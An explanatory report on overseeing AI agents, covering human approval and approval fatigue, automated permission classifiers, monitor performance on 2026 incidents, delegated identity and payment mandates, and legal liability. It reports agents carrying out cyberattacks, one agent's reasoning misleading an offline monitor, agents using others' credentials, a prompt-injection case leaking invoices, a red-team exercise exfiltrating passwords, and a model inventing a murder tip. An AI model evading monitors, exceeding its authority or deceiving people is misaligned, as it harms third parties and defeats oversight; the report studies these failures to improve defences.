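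Approval requests often explain very little. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

An agent should ask for approval before taking an action that is public, irreversible, costly or addressed to strangers, such as publishing a post, deleting a file with no backup, or writing to someone for the first time. Reading a page or editing a file with a saved earlier version usually doesn't need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software first refuse forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and ask a person only about the rest.

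An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions could make few requests. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents and judged 0.8 per cent of them irreversible. At that rate, the agent would ask once in 125 actions. However, nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that answers customers' emails would have to ask much more often.

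### Evidence of approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention as people answer more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent by August 2026. A high rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to read.

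The test with 1,053 people gives more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated replacement. Still, real developers could do much better than the testers and miss most dangerous commands.

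Many users also turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off all permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the request did not give enough information.

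Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when a deadline was close. A tool that treats repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust may therefore expand an agent's permissions when its user is just tired of reviewing requests.

People without a technical background did better on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. They were most careful about a public post saying that the user was travelling, which only 21 per cent approved. 35 per cent approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, and 88 per cent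 approved an unrequested call to the airport, which many users might welcome. These participants saw few requests, all in plain language, which may partly explain why they caught more than the coding testers.

Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were prompted about. They blocked only about 40 per cent of overreach, but felt as much in control as the others.

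### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can read every word of a request and still be unable to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can't tell from the request that the file contains raw invoices.

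Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
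| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Showing them a stated consequence instead of the log probably helped too, but the study was too small to rule out chance. This change made no difference when the breach depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests also show whether the action can be undone.

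The best display took twice as long to read as the shortest one. A user might spend half a minute on each of ten requests a day, but is unlikely to do so for hundreds.

### Why fewer requests can catch more

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions a week, 10 of them harmful, and its owner has 30 minutes a week to review them. The software ranks the actions by risk and asks the owner to approve only the top *m*, which leaves 1,800/*m* seconds for each. The owner's chance of spotting a harmful action after *t* seconds is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/30), or 63 per cent after half a minute. All these numbers are invented.

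| Requests a week | Harmful actions among them | Time for each | Chance of spotting each | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 3 seconds | 10% | 1.0 |
| 200 | 9 | 9 seconds | 26% | 2.3 |
| 40 | 8 | 45 seconds | 78% | 6.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 180 seconds | Nearly 100% | 4.0 |

An owner who gets 40 approval requests catches six times as many harmful actions as one who gets 600, even though two harmful actions are never sent to the owner for review. Ten requests are too few, because most of the harmful actions then run without review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in a simulation of reviewers who tire.

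The advantage depends on the software choosing the right 40 requests. If it picked them at random, they would contain fewer than one harmful action on average, and the owner would catch about 0.5 a week, half as many as by glancing at everything. With five such agents each sending 40 requests, and the same 30 minutes to review them all, the owner would have nine seconds per request, and the share of harmful actions caught would fall from 62 to 21 per cent.

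A sandbox can reduce the number of requests without any need to rank them, because the agent needs approval only when it tries to reach something outside the sandbox. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut requests by 84 per cent in Anthropic's own use. In the same total time, a user could give each remaining request about six times as much attention. A user can also approve a plan once instead of approving every step, but must then do so before knowing what the agent will read along the way.

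An employer can also check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests doing this, choosing reviewers with the relevant expertise, and dropping output targets that penalize careful review.

Experienced users tend to replace approvals with interruptions. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic sees this as active monitoring. But the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of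 how often users prevent harm. An interruption can also come too late, as when Summer Yue's agent trashed hundreds of emails.

### Letting a second model decide

In automated approval, a second model judges the agent's actions in the user's place. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic describes how it handles each action:

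1. Tools that only read, and narrow actions the user has already allowed, run without a check.
2. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. A classifier judges everything else before it runs. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

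The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. This makes it harder for the agent or a hostile web page to sway its decision. But the classifier also can't check whether the agent found a detail, such as a job number, in a real record or made it up.

In Anthropic's tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for real actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to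 let it overwrite the work's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, tested auto mode on such unclear requests. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of all actions in the study were file edits that never reached the classifier. Among the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the bad ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the good ones. The researchers made the requests ambiguous on purpose, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, but people do give agents vague instructions.

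In the tester study, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the clearly dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not requested. This comparison is weaker, because users who chose different modes may also have been doing different kinds of work.

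In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automated approval is better than making users constantly click to approve actions, but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. He doubts that any classifier could spot a malicious package presented as a normal step in running a project's tests, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

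### Would these checks have stopped the 2026 break-ins?

In September, Anthropic ran several automatic checks on the records of its three main incidents. The new live monitors it had built in response to those incidents reliably caught the behaviour.

The cyber classifiers would have blocked all three attacks. They flagged more than 40 per cent of the actions in each record, including many from before the agent reached the internet. However, they would also have blocked the exercises, because the instructions asked for a cyberattack.

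Auto mode would have stopped two of the three runs. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked like a normal exercise. In a few resampled runs, Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

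The rule about repeated blocks makes the difference between these percentages matter more than it appears to. If the blocks came at random, Mythos 5 would reach three in a row after about 7 actions on average, and Opus 4.7 after about 11. The research model would probably reach the limit of 20 blocks first, after almost 300 actions, and by then it could have done a lot of damage. Real blocks tend to cluster, so a person might find out sooner, but they would still have to recognise the attack.

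The agent's own reasoning misled an offline monitor, which reviews records after the event, into missing the Mythos 5 incident.

### Whom does approval protect?

The best argument for human approval is that users know things that software doesn't. A shop owner may know that a customer is recently bereaved and shouldn't get a cheerful reminder about an unpaid bill. The owner can also change their mind. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused three-quarters of unsafe requests when the display explained the consequences, so their judgement is useful if the software explains what they are approving.

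Critics can answer that approval often shifts blame to users without giving them more control. In Yan's experiment, users in the group that set standing rules had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. A company could call each of those approvals the user's decision. Yet participants who approved every action spent only about eight seconds on each. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* accepts part of this criticism. It argues that office workers shouldn't be expected to judge shell commands, and that products for them need a fixed boundary instead.

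Approval also fails if someone has deceived the user. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but contained an instruction to send out passwords. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. An approval request would have gone to the same colleague, who believed the task was legitimate. A network limit could have blocked the transfer regardless of what the colleague believed.

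Asking for approval may not protect third parties, because the person who approves an action is not the person it harms. A request before the false murder tip would probably have helped, since nobody at Anthropic wanted to mislead the police. A request would not have stopped the Reddit comments, because the researchers wanted to post them. MJ Rathbun's operator might have approved the attack on Shambaugh without reading it.

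Auto mode has a similar limit, because its classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action. There are some actions it should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service, and a user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Developers could protect strangers in a similar way, for example by blocking further messages to anyone who has asked an agent to stop, even if the agent's owner clicks "approve".

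## How can an agent prove whom it acts for and what it may spend?

An agent can prove whom it acts for by presenting a statement digitally signed by its user. The statement names the agent, lists what it may do and expires on a set date. A similar statement can contain a spending cap, which a payment company's software checks before releasing any money. Parts of this already work, but the main standards were still drafts in late 2026. These statements prove only that the user gave permission, and an agent with its user's full permission can still harm other people.

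### What the receiving side sees

Suppose a small theatre's website receives a request to reserve forty seats. It may come from a teacher, from an agent the teacher asked to book for a school trip, or from an agent whose user wanted four seats. The three requests can look identical to the theatre's server. Limits on the user's side, such as a short list of tools the agent may use, don't help the theatre tell the requests apart, because the theatre doesn't know about those limits.

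*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of the same problem. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it access to every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

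People now commonly give agents their own passwords, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists. A company then struggles to tell the agent from the customer, and its logs record the agent's actions as the customer's.

### Delegated identity, step by step

South and colleagues propose that a service should be able to check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has allowed the action. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one site with an account from another and let a calendar app read their flight bookings.

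The design relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to sign a document, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the document afterwards, the check fails.

Suppose Maria wants her agent to reserve four seats at the theatre:

1. **Maria's identity.** Maria logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for its users' accounts. It issues a signed token with information about her.
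2. **The agent's identity.** Maria registers the agent with the same provider, or the agent's vendor does this automatically. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its limitations.
3. **The delegation.** Maria signs a third token, which refers to the other two and allows the agent to reserve up to four seats at this theatre. It includes an expiry time and an address where services can check whether she has withdrawn it.
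4. **The check.** The agent presents the tokens with its request. The theatre's software verifies the signatures, the expiry time and the scope. It refuses a request for forty seats, even though the agent is genuine.

The last check needs a scope that ordinary software can compare with the request. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the user's wishes into precise rules for the user to review. They don't trust a model to enforce plain-language rules by itself.

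Expiry ends a delegation even if nobody notices a problem. Revocation, or withdrawing permission early, works only if services check for it. If Maria's token lasts eight hours and she revokes it after one, a theatre that checks hourly could accept it for up to another hour, and one that never checks could accept it for the remaining seven. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies and standards groups that answered a NIST consultation want agents to have their own credentials and revocation to work at machine speed.

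*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares linking an agent to a legal identity with putting a licence plate on a car, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing everyone the driver's name. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold Maria's name and release it only when someone has a good reason to ask. An agent's identifier could also connect it to any helper agents it creates and to its activity on several sites, which an ordinary login token can't do.

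An identifier could come with certificates about the agent, such as how it handles private data. These certificates are only as reliable as their issuer. Chan and colleagues cite the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

### Signed web requests

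Automated visitors usually identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a User-Agent, which any program can copy. Some sites also check the visitor's network address, but many agents run on rented cloud computers, so the site may learn more about the cloud company than about its customer.

Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, each request from an agent includes a signature that other programs can't forge without the private key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. Each request also includes that address, so the website can fetch the keys and check the signature. The website can then allow, slow down or block everything signed under that address, much as it does with self-declared names today.

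A valid signature proves only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, say explicitly that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The theatre could learn which company's agent requested forty seats, but it would still need something like Maria's delegation token to know that she had allowed four.

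The draft requires the signature to cover the website's name and the address of the keys, but not the page or the contents of a form. Anyone who captured the signature could therefore reuse it for a different request to the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. A provider can limit this reuse by also signing the page address and a digital fingerprint of the contents. An agent that submits forms should sign both, because otherwise the signature doesn't prove what the agent wrote.

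The draft also has no revocation mechanism. If someone steals a key, the provider can remove it from the published list, but websites that saved the list will keep accepting the key until their copy expires. In the draft's example, a copy expires after a day.

Signed requests would have helped in some of the 2026 incidents. If Anthropic's agents had signed theirs, the Philadelphia police could have traced the false murder tip to the company on their own. Signing would have helped less against MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer, because its anonymous operator could have published keys at a throwaway address. The protocol doesn't stop anyone from abandoning an address and switching to a new one.

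### One purchase with Google's payment protocol

Online payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy". Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, replaces the click with signed authorisations called mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The user won't be there to approve the purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the technical specification, sets out the steps:

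1. The shopping agent repeats the request back to the user and drafts two "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the conditions on what to buy, and the Payment Mandate contains the budget and the permitted cards.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows both mandates to the user, who confirms them with a fingerprint, for example, and signs. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
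3. When the tickets go on sale, the seller sends the agent a signed offer listing the seats and the price, say $940.
4. The agent completes and signs "closed" versions of both mandates for this offer. Each contains a hash of the offer, which is a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the price or the seats.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, compares the closed Payment Mandate with the user's limits. If everything matches, it releases a payment credential for this purchase.
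6. The seller checks that the Checkout Mandate matches its offer and meets the user's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase.
7. The seller and the processor issue signed receipts.

The Payment Mandate therefore contains the spending cap, and the credential provider enforces the cap, sometimes together with the card network. AP2 requires ordinary code to do the checking, so if a hostile page persuaded the agent to offer $4,000 for the tickets, the payment would fail. The seller also doesn't have to see the budget, and might raise the price to $1,000 if it did.

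The protection is weaker if an agent tries to use the same mandate twice. The specification forbids this unless the first attempt was rejected, but the rule applies to the shopping agent, which the specification also treats as a potential attacker. If the agent placed two $600 orders at the same moment, each would be under the $1,000 cap, and only a company that kept track of used mandates would notice. *Provable Authority* (2026) reports that Lan and colleagues have added single-use enforcement to AP2 to deal with such problems. The paper's own protocol reserves the money before approving an order, so only $400 would be left for the second order.

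Software must also be able to check every condition in a mandate. It can't check "close to the main stage", so the agent might turn that phrase into a list of seating blocks. If the agent lists the wrong blocks and the user signs the mandate without noticing, every later check will pass. A seller who is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

### What evidence remains in a dispute

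If the user later complains about the seats, an investigator can collect the two mandates and the two receipts, recompute the hashes to confirm that they belong to the same purchase, and compare the seats with the signed conditions. The seller should have refused the order if the seats are outside the listed blocks. Otherwise, the user signed conditions that allowed them.

These records can't show what the user originally told the agent, so they may not settle a dispute about whether the agent misunderstood. AP2 also lets companies rely on an agent provider they trust instead of the user's signature, in which case the evidence is only as reliable as the provider. The specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep the records or how to resolve disputes.

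### Mastercard's scheme and current adoption

Mastercard developed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google and launched it in March 2026. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes a tamper-resistant record that links the consumer's identity, the instructions and the agent's action, so that the consumer, merchant and card issuer can consult the same evidence. Each party sees only the part it needs. AP2 specifies who must check what during a purchase, while Verifiable Intent focuses on recording consent and should also work with other payment protocols.

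Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead authenticates the agent to the merchant. A merchant might want proof of both the agent's identity and its instructions, since a recognised agent can exceed what it was told to do, and the wrong agent can end up with a valid instruction.

Many companies have announced support for these schemes, but there is little evidence of use. Adyen, Fiserv, IBM and several others back Verifiable Intent, and Mastercard plans to build it into its Agent Pay service. AP2 still has a pre-release version number, as The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* points out. No backer appears to have published how many purchases go through these schemes.

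In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks still don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. Competing schemes are another obstacle, since a shop that can check one kind of mandate may be unable to read another. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

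### Where the standards stood in late 2026

| Work | Organisation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet | First working-group draft, September 2026 |
| Logging in as an agent | FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys | Working group announced in April 2026 |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | FIDO Alliance | Under development from the companies' contributions |
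| Card payments by agents | EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards | Draft framework, open for comment |
| Demonstration of agent identity | NIST | Planned |

The IETF work is behind schedule. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, the group aimed to submit its main specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but in September it was still on its first official draft. The same blog reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, already verifies these signatures.

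The FIDO Alliance (2026) chose members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI to lead its new group on agent authentication, and members from Mastercard and Visa to lead its work on payments. Companies that would use the standards are therefore writing them, which should help adoption, but shops and users of open-source agents may have less influence.

NIST began with a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), which drew more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November the agency had released a summary of the comments but was still gathering feedback, and it had yet to write a draft project description, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands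 for "Super Intelligence", the page's new term for AI.)

NIST thinks companies can already manage many of their own agents with existing standards. Consumers' agents are harder to manage because a shop has no control over the software its customers choose. In April, *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covered a delegation from beginning to end, and each draft published since covers only part of it.

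### What proof of identity can't do

A delegation token has the same limit as an approval request, since it records only the user's consent. MJ Rathbun's operator could have signed a token allowing the agent to blog about its work, and that token would have covered the attack on the volunteer. It would at least have let the volunteer trace the operator. The thank-you emails from AI Village's agents were unwanted even though the organisation behind them was publicly known.

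If a stranger's text redirects an agent, the agent still holds valid tokens, so a service will accept any request those tokens allow. Identity checks can also fail if an agent finds and uses someone else's credentials, as several did in the 2026 tests. The service then treats the agent's requests as coming from the credentials' owner.

Agents can also leave their requests unsigned. Meunier and Major stress that a website can't learn anything about a sender from a missing signature, because most requests are unsigned. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors, of whom 900 are people and 100 are agents, and only 60 of the agents sign their requests. If the site refused all unsigned visitors, it would turn away 900 people to stop 40 agents. If it accepted them, it would let in all 40 agents, probably including most of the agents with something to hide. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate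 channel with faster access, so that honest agents have a reason to identify themselves, but they expect monitoring to miss incidents if few agents use the channel.

Identifying the person behind an agent takes away some of that person's privacy. Someone who asks an agent to contact a newspaper about an employer's misconduct may have good reason to stay anonymous, and Chan and colleagues accept that linking agents to people won't suit every use. Leaked records could also show attackers which sites a person's agent visits often, and so where to plant instructions for it.

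Several design choices limit how much an agent reveals about the person it acts for. Meunier and Major advise that signing keys represent a company or a role rather than an individual. South and colleagues describe credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs, such as that a verified adult is responsible for the agent. The software for these credentials is less mature than for ordinary logins. A site could also ask for more proof for riskier requests. The theatre doesn't need to know who is reading its opening hours, but it could reasonably require a signed delegation before it holds forty seats.

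## Who may keep agents out, and who answers for the harm they do?

Site owners may bar agents in their terms and block those they can recognise. In the United States, however, they might struggle to use anti-hacking law against a company whose agent visits a site on a customer's behalf. It is less clear who is responsible for harm, because many laws depend on what a person knew or intended, and an agent can do damage that nobody knew about at the time.

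### Amazon's case for keeping agents out

The leading court case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers sent a letter accusing Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently in the store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later.

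The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is largely about identification. Perplexity chose not to have its agent identify itself in its User-Agent line. That identification would have let Amazon block the agent, as Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. An agent that identifies itself honestly is therefore easier to keep out than one that looks like an ordinary browser.

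In September 2026, Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also complains that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

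Shops have good reason to worry about agents' mistakes. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* describes a Visa study of 22 models in which shopping agents failed in about 43 per cent of runs. In more than half of the failures, the agent bought something that didn't match the customer's requirements, so agents made a wrong purchase in over a fifth of all runs.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep rival agents out. It launched its own agents in 2025, and its chief executive has indicated that it might welcome outside agents on suitable commercial terms. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity argues that Amazon objects because agents don't look at its advertising.

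Other companies set different limits. Walmart and Sephora admit selected agents, while eBay and United Airlines restrict or block some of what agents do. Gap and Coach let agents browse their catalogues but not buy, so agents can't make wrong purchases but people can still use them to compare prices.

### Why the anti-hacking claim failed

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. In March 2026, a district judge found that Amazon would probably win and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

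The appeals judges based their decision on how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser, on the user's own computer, communicates with Amazon. The judges reasoned as follows:

1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The agent is neither, so it is a tool.
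2. To access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's.
3. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the agent's help, and Perplexity did not.

Amazon had argued, reasonably, that Perplexity's servers directed the agent, so the agent's actions were Perplexity's own. At the June hearing, according to Stockopedia, one of the judges suggested that the user could be seen as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. The same court had once held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, but it had assumed without discussion that the company itself accessed Facebook.

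Perplexity also benefited from the rule that courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, because this law is mainly a criminal one. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

Smith stressed that the ruling was narrow. It covers only this record and these laws, and the judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions on other grounds, such as negligence. A company that ran the whole browser on its own servers would connect to Amazon directly, so it might not be able to use the same defence. Amazon may still enforce its terms of service against its customers. In its message to Muse users, Amazon cites those terms and doesn't mention hacking.

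The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In November the district judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

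### The users' case for a right of access

Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues that people should have a legal right to use any software they choose to reach their own data and the online services they depend on. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which makes tools for agents and would benefit from such a right.

Boulos argues that software gives companies an advantage over their users. Airlines use it to set the highest fare a customer will pay, and social media companies use it to hold people's attention. An agent that worked only for its user could compare fares across airlines or filter a feed, but platforms can block it. Boulos doubts that existing law can help. Competition law deals with monopolies, whereas companies across the whole industry refuse access. Discrimination law doesn't fit either, because the platforms refuse everyone's agents alike.

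In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) describe what might happen if the large platforms also control the agents. They call such agents "platform agents". A platform agent could steer its user towards the company's own products or towards sellers who pay the company, and a user who relied on the agent would have fewer chances to notice. Switching to another agent would be difficult, because the new one would lack years of knowledge about the user's habits.

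Kapoor and colleagues propose an alternative, the "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and might run on the user's own computer. They want broad public access to computing power and independent models, common standards for safety and for connecting systems, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors. If the largest shops admitted only their own agents and those of their partners, an advocate would have little to offer.

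Civil-liberties groups also worry about the effect on research. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity's position in court, called the August ruling a win for journalists and researchers who study online platforms, and for users.

A right of access would also help agents that are not loyal to their users. Muse belongs to Meta, one of the largest platform companies, so the right could help one platform collect data from another. Agents from smaller companies may also be disloyal. Two Comet users sued Perplexity on 27 November, alleging that the browser sent the company the full address of every page they visited after they turned off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that the court has not ruled on the claims.

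The case for access is also much stronger for some actions than for others. Someone who uses an agent to check their own orders mainly affects themselves and the shop. An agent that submits code or posts in a forum takes up strangers' time, which is why matplotlib requires a responsible person behind every contribution and r/changemyview bans AI comments. These volunteer communities are not protecting a dominant market position. Lawmakers could give people a right to use agents on their own accounts and still let communities refuse agents' contributions.

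One possible compromise for large platforms is to require agents to identify themselves, but let platforms refuse them only for specific reasons, such as fraud. At present, an agent's maker has little reason to accept the identification requirement without that limit on refusals.

### Who was responsible for the false murder tip?

At least four parties can influence what an agent does to a website. The table lists these parties for the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police.

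| Party | What it could have done | Who it was |
|---|---|---|
| The user who started the agent | Forbidden form submissions and checked what the agent sent | Anthropic's testers |
| The developer of the model | Trained the model not to invent eyewitness accounts | Anthropic |
| The maker of the agent software | Made the browser tool stop before submitting a form | Apparently Anthropic |
| The owner of the site | Required a login or a check that the sender was human | Philadelphia police |

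Most of the responsibility belongs to Anthropic, which had at least two of the first three roles. The police could have required a login, but that might also have kept away murder witnesses who are afraid to give their names, so accepting anonymous tips was a reasonable choice.

It is much harder to say whether anyone broke the law. Geo.tv (2026) reports that Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give the police a false report. The offence includes offering information about a crime when "he knows he has no information" about it. The law applies to "a person", which doesn't fit a model. A company can count as a person under many laws, but it is hard to argue that a company knowingly made a report that none of its staff knew about.

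The law firm Shumaker sees this as a general problem. When a law depends on what somebody "knows" or "intends", a court may have to decide whose knowledge and intent count when an agent acts. At the June hearing, one of the Ninth Circuit judges asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

A negligence claim would avoid the question of knowledge, because it depends on whether someone took reasonable care. A court might consider it careless that Anthropic's instructions didn't rule out form submissions on randomly chosen websites. But such a claim normally requires damage, and this tip went to spam. If detectives had questioned an innocent person because of it, that person would have had a much stronger case.

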